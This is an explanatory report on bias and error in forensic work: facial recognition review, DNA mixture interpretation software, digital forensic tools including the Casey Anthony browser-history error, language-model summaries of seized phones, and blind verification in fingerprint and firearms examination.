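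A police force that sets the threshold at zero will still get lookalikes, because ranking selects for them just as a threshold does. In a database of a million strangers, the one who most resembles the probe image is roughly a one-in-a-million match, at the far end of the strictest band. In a larger database, the top-ranked stranger is likely to be a closer lookalike than any the 801 reviewers saw. Better software can also make the task harder by finding closer lookalikes, and Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which newer algorithms did so.

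False acceptance in the strictest band varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although all four were about equally accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues argue that before agencies buy an algorithm, they should test how well people catch its errors. That is sensible, but the study is too small to justify recommending any particular product. Each algorithm contributed only three false matches to each band, so the differences may reflect those particular faces.

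### Combining two independent judgements

If a reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer tends to use it badly, an agency can collect the two judgements separately and have software combine them. Researchers call this fusion. The reviewer rates how alike the faces are without seeing the score. The software then converts its own score, *s*, to the reviewer's scale and averages the two:

converted score = (s − lowest s) ÷ (highest s − lowest s) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

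fused score = (converted score + reviewer's rating) ÷ 2

For example, suppose the algorithm's scores on a set of pairs run from 0.2 to 0.9 and the reviewer's ratings run from 1 to 7, where 7 means certainly the same person. A score of 0.55 is halfway up the algorithm's range, so it converts to 4 on the reviewer's scale. If the reviewer gives the pair a 6, the fused score is 5. Like the algorithm's original score, the fused score is not a probability.

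UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which combining one examiner's judgements with the leading algorithm's gave perfect accuracy, which neither achieved alone. In *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues combined an algorithm's scores with the ratings of 73 people, from students to forensic face examiners. They found that combining the two helps when the person and the algorithm are about equally accurate, but does harm when one is much worse than the other.

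The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random pair of images of the same person receives a higher rating than a random pair of different people, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The algorithm scored 0.947. When the researchers combined each person's ratings with the algorithm's scores, the average rose to 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst scored 0.874. When they combined ratings only for people whose accuracy was within 0.092 of the algorithm's, and otherwise used the algorithm's scores alone, the average was 0.969 and no result fell below 0.947. Someone who scored 0.855, well below the algorithm, could therefore still improve its decisions.

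Averaging two judges' assessments can help because each can be right where the other is wrong. If the judges are close in accuracy, this happens often enough to make averaging worthwhile. If one is much less accurate, including that judge mostly adds mistakes.

An agency can't simply adopt 0.092 as its own limit, because the best limit was 0.188 on a second test with 20 difficult pairs and a different algorithm. Phillips and colleagues also used the same data to choose each limit and to measure its benefit, which tends to make the benefit look larger than it would be with new reviewers.

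The algorithm in the first test is also old, published in 2015. The newer algorithm in Carragher and Hancock's experiments made no errors on a longer version of the same test, so fusion could not have improved its score. Fusion can help only on images that the algorithm sometimes gets wrong. Poor surveillance frames are the obvious example, but an agency would need to measure how accurate its reviewers and software are on such frames before deciding whose judgements to combine.

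Neither test used candidate lists, in which every face already has a fairly high score. An agency that tries fusion on such lists should keep both original judgements on file, so that a detective or a court can see whether they matched. Carragher and Hancock add that the reviewer must be able to flag an obvious mistake, such as a candidate of the wrong sex, which averaging could hide.

### Setting up the review

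For agencies that do not use fusion, Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal is to remove the candidates' personal details, hide the scores and shuffle the order, as some fingerprint examiners have suggested for AFIS. In a less strict version, which works like LSU, the reviewer sees the scores only after recording her decision, and any change she then makes is also recorded.

Mueller and colleagues' participants always rated a pair of faces without help before seeing the algorithm's answer. Yet within the first quarter of the experiment, those who saw yes-or-no answers had become readier to say "match" in their unaided ratings too, because the answers for earlier pairs influenced their first ratings of later ones. A reviewer should therefore finish reviewing the whole list before she sees any of the scores. Even then, the scores may affect how she approaches the next case.

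Stewart and Kukucka also recommend reminding reviewers that the right person may not be on the list, and showing them one candidate at a time so that they don't just choose the best of the group. Both ideas come from research on witness lineups. Howard and colleagues cite a mock lineup experiment in which people who saw faces one after another needed a closer resemblance to declare a match than people who saw them together. Showing candidates one at a time therefore makes reviewers more cautious but not necessarily better at telling faces apart, so it would probably prevent some false matches but also cause reviewers to miss some true ones. Adding known-innocent fillers, such as people who had died before the crime, would at least expose some of the false matches.

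Choosing better reviewers may improve accuracy more than any change to the screen. Training has had small and inconsistent effects, whereas the best and worst of the passport staff, including the specialist examiners, differed in accuracy by 65 percentage points. White and colleagues propose testing staff on realistic candidate lists and giving the work to those who do well. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes such a test for the Australian Passport Office. The test has two versions, each with 80 application photographs. Because some people do well on any one test by luck, an agency can select staff with one version and use the other to check that they are better.

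To test reviewers, a police force would need candidate lists made from the kind of surveillance images it uses, including many lists that don't contain the right person. It should also test whether scores and case details sway the people it selects, since an accurate reviewer can still be biased. If too few people do well, the force can have two reviewers rate each candidate separately and average their ratings. Phillips and colleagues found that this works best when the two are about equally accurate, so the force should use the test results to pair reviewers.

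## Interpreting DNA mixtures and setting the software's inputs

A swab from a gun or a rape victim's body often holds DNA from several people, and analysts call such a sample a mixture. The laboratory copies the DNA at about 20 markers, places on the chromosomes where people vary, and a machine charts the result as a row of peaks. Each peak represents an allele, one of the forms a marker can take. Everybody has two alleles at each marker, one from each parent. If the chart shows alleles 10, 11 and 12 at a marker, two people could have produced them in six different ways. For example, one person might have 10 and 11 and the other two copies of 12, or one might have 10 and 12 and the other 11 and 12. Taller peaks generally mean more DNA, which helps the analyst work out which alleles belong together. But if someone left only a trace, some of their alleles may not show up at all (drop-out).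 The copying process also adds small false peaks called stutter, which can look like a faint contributor's alleles, so the analyst has to judge which peaks are real alleles.

### The Georgia rape case

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used a real case to test whether outside information affects this judgement. After a 1993 gang rape in Georgia, one of the attackers accused other men as part of a plea deal. Georgia law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution depended on the DNA, and even an inconclusive result would probably have kept the accusation out of court. The original analysts, who knew about the deal, reported that they could not exclude one of the accused men as a contributor to the mixture.

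The researchers gave the same charts to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, who had about nine years' experience on average. These analysts also received the profiles of the victim and three suspects, along with technical details such as the DNA concentration, but nothing about the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts. (A later line of the paper gives 14 exclusions, a misprint that would bring the total to 19.)

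This is weak evidence that the plea deal caused the original conclusion, because the two groups differed in more than context. The 17 analysts worked years later, under their own laboratory's guidelines. The study gave no group both the charts and the plea-deal story, so it can't separate the story's effect from differences in training, rules or date. The original conclusion is also a single result, and one of the 17 analysts reached it without hearing the story. The 95% confidence interval for that 1-in-17 rate extends to about 29%.

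The choice of case is another problem. According to Boise State University, where Hampikian works, he suggested this case as a real example of bias when Dror asked for one to study. If researchers choose a case because its result looks wrong, most new analysts will probably disagree with that result, whether or not bias caused it. Dror and Hampikian acknowledged that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

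The disagreement among the 17 is more informative. They worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and saw the same charts, yet between them they reached all three possible conclusions. The paper also cites an exercise in which laboratories calculated statistics from identical charts and got answers ranging from one in about 435,000 to one in 1.2 quadrillion.

The man was Kerry Robinson. Hampikian later worked with Cybergenetics, a company that makes DNA software, to reanalyse the mixture. Boise State University reports that they found a randomly chosen African American was over 1,800 times more likely than Robinson to explain it. A judge vacated Robinson's 2002 conviction in January 2020, after he served 17 years of a 20-year sentence, according to News4Jax's *DNA analysis clears Georgia man who served 17 years* (2020). The new analysis shows that the original DNA testimony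 was wrong, but it does not show why.

### What the analyst still chooses

The software that helped to free Robinson uses a method called probabilistic genotyping. It considers many combinations of alleles that the contributors might have, and weighs each by how well it explains the peaks, allowing for stutter and drop-out. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(peaks | an unknown person contributed instead)

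A ratio above 1 supports the first proposition and a ratio below 1 supports the second. *Overcoming Bias in DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Perlin, 2016) presented the Georgia results as a problem that software could solve. Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, sells such a program.

NIST's *Forensic DNA Interpretation and Human Factors* (2024), by an expert group, recommends that laboratories adopt this kind of software but warns that it does not remove human judgement. The table adapts several of the group's examples of choices that people still have to make.

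| What the analyst decides | How case information could affect it |
|---|---|
| Which peaks are real | Told that a stain is blood, she expects one person's DNA and dismisses a disputed peak as stutter |
| How many people contributed | In a serious case, she settles on four because her laboratory does not interpret mixtures of five |
| Who is assumed to be present | Told that the complainant has a boyfriend, she attributes faint alleles to him |
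| Which propositions to compare | She tests the suspect against a stranger and overlooks his brother, whom nobody has mentioned |
| Whether to rerun the software | She accepts a doubtful run because the ratio fits the detective's theory |

Assuming that a particular person contributed to a mixture can make the result much more accurate. In one study that NIST describes, researchers compared a two-person mixture with the DNA of six non-contributors who were related to the true contributors. When the researchers didn't assume that any particular person had contributed, the six relatives received likelihood ratios from 740 million to about four trillion, sometimes higher than the ratio for the fainter true contributor. When the researchers took peak heights into account and assumed a known contributor, the software excluded the relatives. The benefit depends on the assumption being sound, and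 no standard specifies when an analyst should make one.

The choice of propositions can also mislead a court even when the calculation is correct. Suppose a knife carries a two-person mixture. The peaks are ten billion times as likely if the stabbing victim contributed as if she did not. Assuming she did, they are only ten times as likely if the other contributor is the suspect as if it is an unknown person. An analyst who compares "the victim and the suspect" with "two unknown people" gets the product, 100 billion. Nearly all of that figure comes from the evidence that the victim contributed, but a jury might take the whole figure as evidence against the suspect.

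### How the number of contributors changes the result

The simplest way to estimate the number of contributors is to find the marker with the most peaks, halve that count and round up. Five peaks, for example, mean at least three people. Stutter can make this estimate too high, while drop-out and shared alleles can make it too low. In *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures* (2023), laboratories following their own procedures gave the right number 79% of the time, and most of the wrong estimates were too high.

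A simplified calculation for one contributor at one marker shows why the number matters. Let *w* be the weight the software gives to a pair of alleles, and *f* the share of people who have that pair:

LR at one marker = *w* of the suspect's pair ÷ sum of (*w* × *f*) over all possible pairs

Suppose each plausible pair of alleles occurs in 5% of people. With the right number of contributors, the software gives the true contributor's pair a weight of 0.9 and one other pair 0.1. If the analyst assumes one contributor too many, the software can explain the peaks in more ways, and it might give the true pair 0.4 and each of 12 other pairs 0.05.

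| | Right number | One person too many |
|---|---|---|
| True contributor: weight of his pair | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| True contributor: ratio | 18 | 8 |
| Innocent man: weight of his pair | 0 | 0.05 |
| Innocent man: ratio | 0 | 1 |

The evidence against the true contributor weakens, and the result for the innocent man changes from an exclusion to neutral. The software multiplies the ratios from all the markers, so a fall from 18 to 8 at each of 20 markers would reduce the true contributor's overall ratio by a factor of about 11 million.

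Tests on real mixtures show the same pattern, mainly for faint contributors. In *Experiments on the number of contributors, two fewer and two more*, Cheng, Bright and Buckleton deliberately gave the program STRmix the wrong number of contributors for 49 mixtures. When the number was two too high, the likelihood ratios for most true contributors barely changed, but some fell towards 1. The ratios for non-contributors rose towards 1.

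When Cheng and colleagues set the number of contributors two too low, STRmix could not interpret 25 of the 30 mixtures, because at some marker there were more alleles than that number of people could have. In the other five, the likelihood ratios for strong contributors generally stayed similar, although the largest increase was about 500-fold. STRmix falsely excluded some weaker contributors. The software therefore catches many large undercounts but can miss smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which leaving out just one person produced likelihood ratios of zero for true contributors.

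Software can wrongly exclude the true source of a DNA sample even when the analyst enters the correct number of contributors. In *Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Software for Single Cell STR Analysis*, STRmix did this for three single-person samples because an allele had dropped out. When the researchers entered two contributors instead of one, it gave high likelihood ratios for all three sources.

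For an unrelated innocent suspect, adding a contributor is more likely to hide an exclusion than to create strong evidence of guilt. That could still matter in a case like Robinson's, where a clear exclusion would have helped the defence more than a neutral result. Relatives of a true contributor face a greater risk. In 2025, *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors* reported that the software correctly excluded most simulated parents, children and siblings, but gave some of them ratios of a million or more. Such errors were more common when the analysis assumed more people than the peaks suggested. This could happen even if the assumed number was correct, because a very faint contributor may leave no usable peaks.

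### Which choices come before the suspect's profile

The analyst can make most of these choices before she sees the suspect's profile, as sequential unmasking requires. NIST recommends that she edit the peaks, document the edits and decide whether the mixture is suitable for interpretation before any comparison. She can also estimate the number of contributors then and decide which people to assume contributed. She should set the propositions before the comparison too, though new information may later require others.

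The software can usually separate the alleles into possible profiles and compare them with the suspect's in one run, but NIST advises against this. Each run produces diagnostic figures that help show how well the program's model fits the peaks. If the analyst sees them together with the suspect's likelihood ratio, the ratio may influence whether she accepts a poor fit. Running the two stages separately lets her accept or reject the interpretation before she sees the ratio.

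When NIST discusses editing peaks before the comparison, it cites the FBI's quality assurance standards and guidelines from SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA methods. The FBI standards matter most in practice, because a laboratory must comply with them to contribute profiles to the national DNA database. SWGDAM also requires that the data support any assumption about the number of contributors or a known person's presence, and that the laboratory document the assumption. The 2024 report is only advisory, but it gives a defence lawyer a useful list of records to request, including the software's output from rejected runs.

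Forbidding all changes after the comparison would cause other errors. A ratio of zero at one marker makes a suspect's overall ratio zero, even if the ratio is well above 1 at every other marker. The zero might come from a mislabelled peak, so the analyst should investigate. NIST would allow her to correct a mistake like this if she discloses in the report that she did so after seeing the suspect's profile. It also warns that an analyst may leave a false exclusion uncorrected for fear of looking biased. But if she looks for mistakes only when the software excludes the suspect, she will correct false exclusions and miss false inclusions. A laboratory should set its criteria for rerunning the software in advance and apply them whichever side the result favours.

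Many laboratories give their analysts case information at the start. In *DNAmix 2021*, a survey of 83 laboratories, 60 usually had the medical examination report in sexual assault cases, and 25 had the police case file. Over 80% had no procedure for filtering case information or controlling when analysts received it.

A laboratory can also withhold too much information from its analysts. In Queensland, Australia, the state laboratory divided its work into separate steps and gave the analysts processing the samples no case context. It also did not send samples below a fixed DNA concentration on for interpretation. A swab from a pool of blood should contain plenty of DNA, but when such swabs fell below the limit, the analysts knew too little about them to recognize that something had gone wrong. An official inquiry in 2022 made more than 100 recommendations. NIST treats the case as a warning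 against removing information that analysts need. Knowing that a swab came from a pool of blood helps an analyst notice a failed test, although it might also influence how she reads a small peak. Information about a suspect's confession should still be withheld, because it doesn't help her notice a failed test or read a peak.

### The developers' reply on reproducibility

When Dror criticised forensic science for inconsistent results, STRmix's developers replied that the software was not the main cause. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the discussion on inconsistency in forensic decisions and results*, re-examined an exercise in which laboratories had calculated ratios for the same mixtures. STRmix tests a random selection of possible explanations, so two runs with identical inputs give slightly different ratios. Analysts' decisions in individual cases and differences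 in laboratory policy each caused more variation than this randomness did, and the total variation was "considerable".

In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, participants' likelihood ratios for a sample with plenty of DNA differed only tenfold, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹. For a faint sample, they ranged from 20,000 to eight million, and five participants excluded the suspect or called the comparison inconclusive. Differences in the number of contributors participants assumed accounted for more of the variation than any other cause.

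The developers defend their program well, but their defence also supports Dror's concern about the people using it. If rerunning the software changes the result little but choosing different inputs changes it a lot, a laboratory should look for bias in the inputs. Buckleton and colleagues suggest sending laboratories the same raw data for a few fairly simple mixtures and comparing their answers. They expect most laboratories to work out why they differ from the majority, but only some to correct the difference. The majority can also be wrong, for example if most laboratories overlook the same faint contributor.

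Tests on mixtures with known contributors can measure accuracy as well as agreement. In *Inter-laboratory Variation in Interpretations, Comparisons, and Statistical Analyses of DNA Mixtures*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) made eight mixtures, paired each with a true contributor and a non-contributor, and analysed 765 responses from 106 participants in 52 laboratories. Most false exclusions and false inclusions occurred alongside a wrong estimate of the number of contributors. False exclusions were much more common when the true contributor had supplied less than 8% of the DNA. Most false inclusions involved one mixture and a sibling of one of its contributors.

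No non-contributor in the study received a likelihood ratio indicating very strong support for inclusion. The few false inclusions may have happened because laboratories reported an inclusion without calculating a statistic, did not assume a known person's presence, or both. These results are reassuring about the software, but the study measured variation between laboratories, not the effect of case information on their choices. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to give analysts the same mixture with different case stories and compare the inputs they chose.

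In 2026, *Artificial intelligence enables scale, consistency, and rigor in forensic identity inference* argued for giving AI a larger part in this work. It attributed inconsistent results partly to analysts' differing skills and cognitive biases, and partly to laboratory policies that override their reasoning about the individual case. Automation would probably help most with deciding which peaks are real and how many people contributed, since a program could make both decisions without case information. The choice of propositions will still depend on what the police and the defence tell the laboratory. If nobody mentions that the suspect has a brother, the laboratory may never use the software to test whether the DNA could be the brother's.

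## Examining digital evidence through forensic tools

An examiner who receives a suspect's phone has to find the evidence among what may be hundreds of thousands of records, whereas a DNA analyst usually knows which sample she has to interpret. Most of the records are in formats that only software can read, so the phone examiner works from what a forensic tool shows her. Her expectations can affect both which records she looks for and how she reads them, and an error made by the tool can look like any other row in a table. Sunde and Franqueira (2023), in *Adding transparency to uncertainty*, note that digital evidence has been a leading cause of, or a contributing factor in, wrongful convictions in England and Wales over the past 15 years.

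### How a tool turns raw data into findings

*An abstract model for digital forensic analysis tools* (Hargreaves, Nelson and Casey, 2024) breaks the process into stages. The tool starts with a copy of the device's storage or, for many phones, a set of files from a backup. It checks a storage copy by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. It then finds the disk's sections, called partitions, lists the files in each, recovers some deleted ones and decodes the files' contents. A browser's history file, for example, becomes a table of web addresses, times and visit counts.

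Each stage depends on the ones before it. If the tool misses a partition, the results omit every file in it, and the examiner may see no sign of a gap. A tool can also list files that don't exist, alter a value or misinterpret it. These errors are usually systematic. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* explains that they appear under particular conditions, so running the same tool again gives the same wrong answer. A tool that has handled a thousand phones correctly may still misread the first one with a new version of an app.

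A forensic tool's output can contain errors even when the run completes successfully. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, processed a public Android data set with a program called ALEAPP. All 388 of its parsers, which decode particular kinds of data, completed successfully, but the researchers found 17 error messages across 13 groups of records when they reviewed the output.

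When a detective tells the examiner what to look for, a hypothesis can steer which keywords, dates and apps she chooses. It can also affect when she stops searching. If she expects a confession in the chats and finds one, she may never open the location data that contradicts it. Finally, she has to decide what the records mean. A timestamp may show that a phone did something at 2 a.m. without showing who was holding it.

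### Fifty-three examiners and one evidence file

In 2021, Nina Sunde, of the Norwegian Police University College, and Itiel Dror tested how case information affects this work. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, they gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same file from a work computer and a scenario about a leak of confidential information. One group also heard that the suspect had confessed, which the researchers called strong guilt. Another heard that he had sided with the workers in a wage conflict (weak guilt), and a third received information suggesting that he was innocent. A control group received only the scenario.

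The researchers counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails, documents and chats, each examiner reported. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11. About two-thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and 26% found four or fewer.

The innocence group found the fewest traces, and the weak-guilt group found significantly more. But examiners who knew of the confession found about as many as the control group. This pattern does not fit a simple theory that examiners search harder when a suspect looks guiltier. Sunde and Dror suggest that the ambiguity of the wage conflict prompted a wider search. A confession might also make examiners feel they have less left to find, though the experiment did not test that.

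Examiners with identical information disagreed a great deal. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient on which 0.80 or more is strong and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The highest score was 0.51, for the strong-guilt group's agreement on which traces they observed. The innocence group scored 0.44. Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that agreement was also low on what the traces meant and what to conclude from them.

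The trace counts don't measure accuracy. All 11 traces were in the file, so the weak-guilt group's extra finds may have made its work more complete. The clearer danger is in the innocence group, where a detective's belief that a suspect was harmless could lead an examiner to overlook evidence. With only about 13 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the study can't reliably estimate the size of the effect or show how often it changes the outcome of a case.

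According to a NIST draft on digital investigation, two examiners can search in different ways, find different information and both be correct. Detectives still need to know that one examiner's report is unlikely to contain everything relevant.

### The 84 visits in the Casey Anthony trial

In 2008, sheriff's investigators in Orlando, Florida, suspected Casey Anthony of killing her daughter Caylee. After finding traces of chloroform, they asked an examiner to search the family computer for that word, according to ClickOrlando's *Cops, prosecutors botched Casey Anthony evidence*. He found it in a deleted Firefox history file, which recorded a Google search for "how to make chloroform" that March, before Caylee disappeared.

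In August 2008, a report from a program called NetAnalysis showed one visit to a web page about chloroform. The examiner wanted times adjusted for daylight saving, which that version could not provide, so he tried another program, CacheBack. It recovered nothing from the file until its developer, John Bradley, had spent several nights correcting the program. CacheBack's December 2009 report then showed 84 visits to the page. At the murder trial in 2011, Bradley testified that someone had searched the site for "chloroform" 84 times, according to ABC7's *Testimony in Casey Anthony trial focuses on web searches*. The prosecution argued that the killing was premeditated, and 84 visits suggest planning far more strongly than one.

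Craig Wilson, the developer of NetAnalysis, later decoded the raw file by hand in Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011). Firefox stored each record as a list of numbered fields, many of which pointed to values elsewhere in the file. Field 86 held the number of visits, and Firefox omitted the field when there had been only one visit. The table compares two of the records with what CacheBack reported.

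| | MySpace, raw record | Chloroform page, raw record | Chloroform page, CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last visit on March 21, 2008 | 15:16:13 | 15:16:34 | 15:16:13 |
| Number of visits | 84 | 1 (no field 86) | 84 |

The raw record also gave the same time for the first and last visits to the chloroform page, confirming that there was only one visit. The time and visit count that CacheBack reported for the page belonged to the MySpace record, which was missing from its results. The program had probably attached values from one record to the address in another.

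Wilson had a commercial interest in a rival's mistake, but anyone with the file can repeat his decoding. Bradley also accepted that there was only one visit, according to ABA Journal's *Expert*.

The conflict between the two reports exposed the error, and the raw data showed which was right. Both reports had existed since 2009, yet the jury first heard the figure of 84 visits. About a week later, the defence brought out the NetAnalysis result by questioning the sheriff's examiner. Bradley says he told the prosecutors about the mistake once he discovered it. ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues* describes how they defended their conduct. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder, but the verdict does not show how much the discrepancy mattered.

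This is a well-documented tool error but a less certain example of confirmation bias. Nobody reconciled the number with the earlier report, perhaps because it suited the prosecution's theory, but no record shows what the investigators were thinking. They also made a mistake that helped the defence. ClickOrlando reports that their timeline of a key day relied on Internet Explorer records, although they knew Anthony preferred Firefox, so they missed 1,247 Firefox entries, including a potentially incriminating search.

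### When several tools agree

Hargreaves and colleagues cite a survey in which 55% of respondents regularly used multiple tools to guard against errors. How much protection a second tool gives on the same data depends on how independent the two tools are. Suppose that one tool in 100 misreads a certain kind of record. The chance that two tools are both wrong is one in 10,000 if their developers wrote them independently, but it remains one in 100 if both tools read the record with the same code library.

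An examiner can also misunderstand a value that a tool has decoded correctly. In the Massachusetts murder case against Karen Read, the defence argued that a witness had searched at 2:27 a.m. for how long it takes to die in the cold, hours before anyone found the victim's body. The defence said its expert had used five tools to reach that conclusion, according to Boston 25 News. Boston 25 News also reported that Ian Whiffin of Cellebrite, which makes phone forensics software, recreated the data on test devices and found that the timestamp recorded when the browser tab came into focus. Another prosecution expert put the search at 6:24 a.m. and said that the witness had reused a tab she had opened earlier for something else (CBS News, 2025).

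Five tools could all display 2:27 correctly without showing what had happened at that time. The experiment on test devices was a better check because it tested what the timestamp meant. Such experiments are slow, and the examiner has to match the phone's software closely, so laboratories can only run them for the few records on which a case depends.

### What the other checks cost

Before opening the data, an examiner can write down rival explanations and the traces each would leave. In a leak inquiry, the suspect may have emailed the document, someone else may have used his account, or malware may have copied it. She would then look for his emails, sign-ins from unfamiliar devices, and malicious programs. Writing the list is quick, but the extra searches take time, and a warrant may not permit all of them. There is also little evidence that this reduces bias. When Lenz and colleagues asked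 police officers to look for contradictions, the officers seemed to plan better next steps, but they rated an innocent man's guilt no lower than officers who weren't asked to.

LSU-E extends the staged release of case information to digital forensics, but staging is harder with a phone than with a fingerprint. The examiner needs to know roughly what happened in order to search, and the phone may contain the suspect's confession in a message to a friend. A case manager can still give her the alleged events and dates, and hold back the detective's opinion and any police confession until she has recorded her first findings. In Sunde and Dror's experiment, the control group found about as many traces as the group that knew of the confession, so withholding a confession need not make a search less thorough. The main drawback is that the examiner must search the data again if the later information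 raises new questions.

Peer review catches little if the reviewer reads only the report, as reviewers of digital examinations in Norway and Britain tend to do. A report can be clear and consistent but still give a wrong figure, such as "84 visits", and it doesn't show which records the examiner never opened. A reviewer who starts again from the copied data can catch both problems, particularly if she doesn't know what the examiner concluded.

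Repeating the work also finds more evidence. Suppose that two examiners each find six of 11 traces, independently of each other. Together they can expect to find:

11 × (1 − (5/11)²) ≈ 8.7

The real gain from a second full examination would be smaller, because both examiners would tend to find the easy traces. Repeating the examination also takes about twice the examiner time, which few laboratories with a backlog can spare in every case. Laboratories could reserve full repetition for serious charges and otherwise have the reviewer re-derive only the decisive findings from the raw data, although this will not reveal what the first examiner missed.

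Courts provide a late and limited check. In Norway, *Digitale bevis* (Sunde and Eiebakke, 2025) gives judges a checklist for assessing digital evidence, but they choose whether to use it.

### Language models that summarise seized data

Cellebrite has added AI summaries of chats and audio messages to its products, as 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio* reported in 2025. Cellebrite's Guardian Investigate platform lets detectives question a phone's contents without waiting for an examiner's report, according to Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones*. The software flags unusual behaviour, such as a phone suddenly going into airplane mode. A Texas sheriff's office that piloted the platform says the software summarised a device with 200,000 text messages in a fraction of the time people would need.

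The speed is valuable, but it means the first person to interpret the evidence is the one who knows the most about the case and may already have a suspect. A detective who thinks a man was hiding his movements will find it suspicious that his phone was in airplane mode, although the man may have been on a flight.

Cellebrite says that users can check the AI's answers against the source evidence. Das and colleagues tested how well that might work with other models. They had three language models each write a report on two phones, then split the reports into 612 claims and checked them. These are the results for the public Android data set:

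| Model | Claims the evidence supported | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 156 of 203 (77%) | 168 of 189 (89%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 of 142 (60%) | 0 of 135 |
| Qwen3 235B | 175 of 202 (87%) | 145 of 189 (77%) |

All three reports included all 27 facts that the researchers had listed as essential, but one report had no valid citations. A reviewer who checked only for those facts would have passed all three. The researchers had determined that the evidence from the other phone supported no reportable findings, but the models still made 48 factual claims about that phone, 38 of them unsupported.

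An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, and some invalid citations may only have had the wrong format. The researchers' two rounds of labelling differed on 118 of the 612 claims, which they then resolved. They tested only one report for each pairing of model and phone, and none of the three models was a leading one, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best current systems perform.

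*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-4 did better at a narrower task. It picked out 42 items from a test phone's databases, and 40 were correct. But it linked a timestamp to Twitter without adequate evidence, and the reported 100% recall assumes that it missed nothing. GPT-4 was instructed to correct inconsistencies in the data, which is risky with evidence. In one example, "heisenbergercarro" in a raw email address became "heisenbergcarro", with the highest possible confidence score. That may be a typing error in the paper, but in a real case the altered address could belong to somebody else.

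No published study appears to have measured how AI summaries affect what digital examiners find or conclude, so the closest evidence comes from other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Professionals may be more careful, since *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Examiners with a backlog still have a strong reason to skip a slow check, so a laboratory should measure how long checking takes, which Das and colleagues did not do, before it counts the time a summary saves.

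Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) argued at a conference session that examiners cannot delegate their duty to validate results, though they saw uses for AI in generating leads and sorting email. An examiner can check a finding that AI reports by opening the original record, but checking what it left out is harder. If she reads 300 randomly chosen messages from those the software set aside and finds nothing relevant, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the set-aside messages are relevant. On a phone with 200,000 such messages, up to about 2,000 could still be relevant.

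## Blind verification and blind proficiency testing

Reviewers of digital evidence often read only the first examiner's report. Examiners who verify fingerprint and bullet comparisons also look at the evidence, but they usually know what the first examiner concluded. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the second firearms examiner can normally read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides both (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

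In a blind proficiency test, the examiner believes she is working on a real case, but the laboratory's quality staff made it up and know the answer. The test therefore shows whether the laboratory gets the answer right, whereas blind verification gives a second opinion on real evidence whose source nobody knows for certain.

### How much a second examiner adds

Suppose that an examiner wrongly identifies one in every 100 pairs of prints from different people. (Studies have found lower average rates, but the round number makes the sums easier.) If a second examiner errs equally often, and independently of the first, both will wrongly identify the same pair once in 10,000 comparisons:

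0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that the second examiner knows the first one's answer and accepts 70% of the wrong identifications. The share of pairs that both get wrong is then:

0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007

Suppose each examiner errs in 1% of comparisons and the verifier repeats 70% of the first examiner's errors. Verification then removes only three errors in ten, leaving seven per 1,000 comparisons. A laboratory that multiplied its examiners' error rates would get one in 10,000, understating the true figure by a factor of 70. The 70% is an assumption, and the real figure probably varies with the laboratory and the difficulty of the prints.

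Blind examiners won't reach one in 10,000 either, because hard evidence misleads both of them. Suppose that 5% of the pairs are close non-matches, that each examiner wrongly identifies 20% of those, and that neither ever errs on the rest. Each examiner's average error rate is still 1%, but both are wrong about the same pair more often:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

In general, for two equally accurate examiners who work separately:

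P(both wrong) = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate between pairs

The variance is zero only if every pair is equally hard.

| Second check | Wrong identifications left per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Verifier knows the answer and accepts 70% of errors | 70 |
| Blind verifier, errors concentrated on hard pairs | 20 |
| Blind verifier, errors fully independent | 1 |

The second check can add very little on a single deceptive pair. Of the participants who judged Koehler and Liu's new close non-match, 28.1% wrongly identified it as a match. Two blind examiners with that error rate would both make the mistake about 8% of the time.

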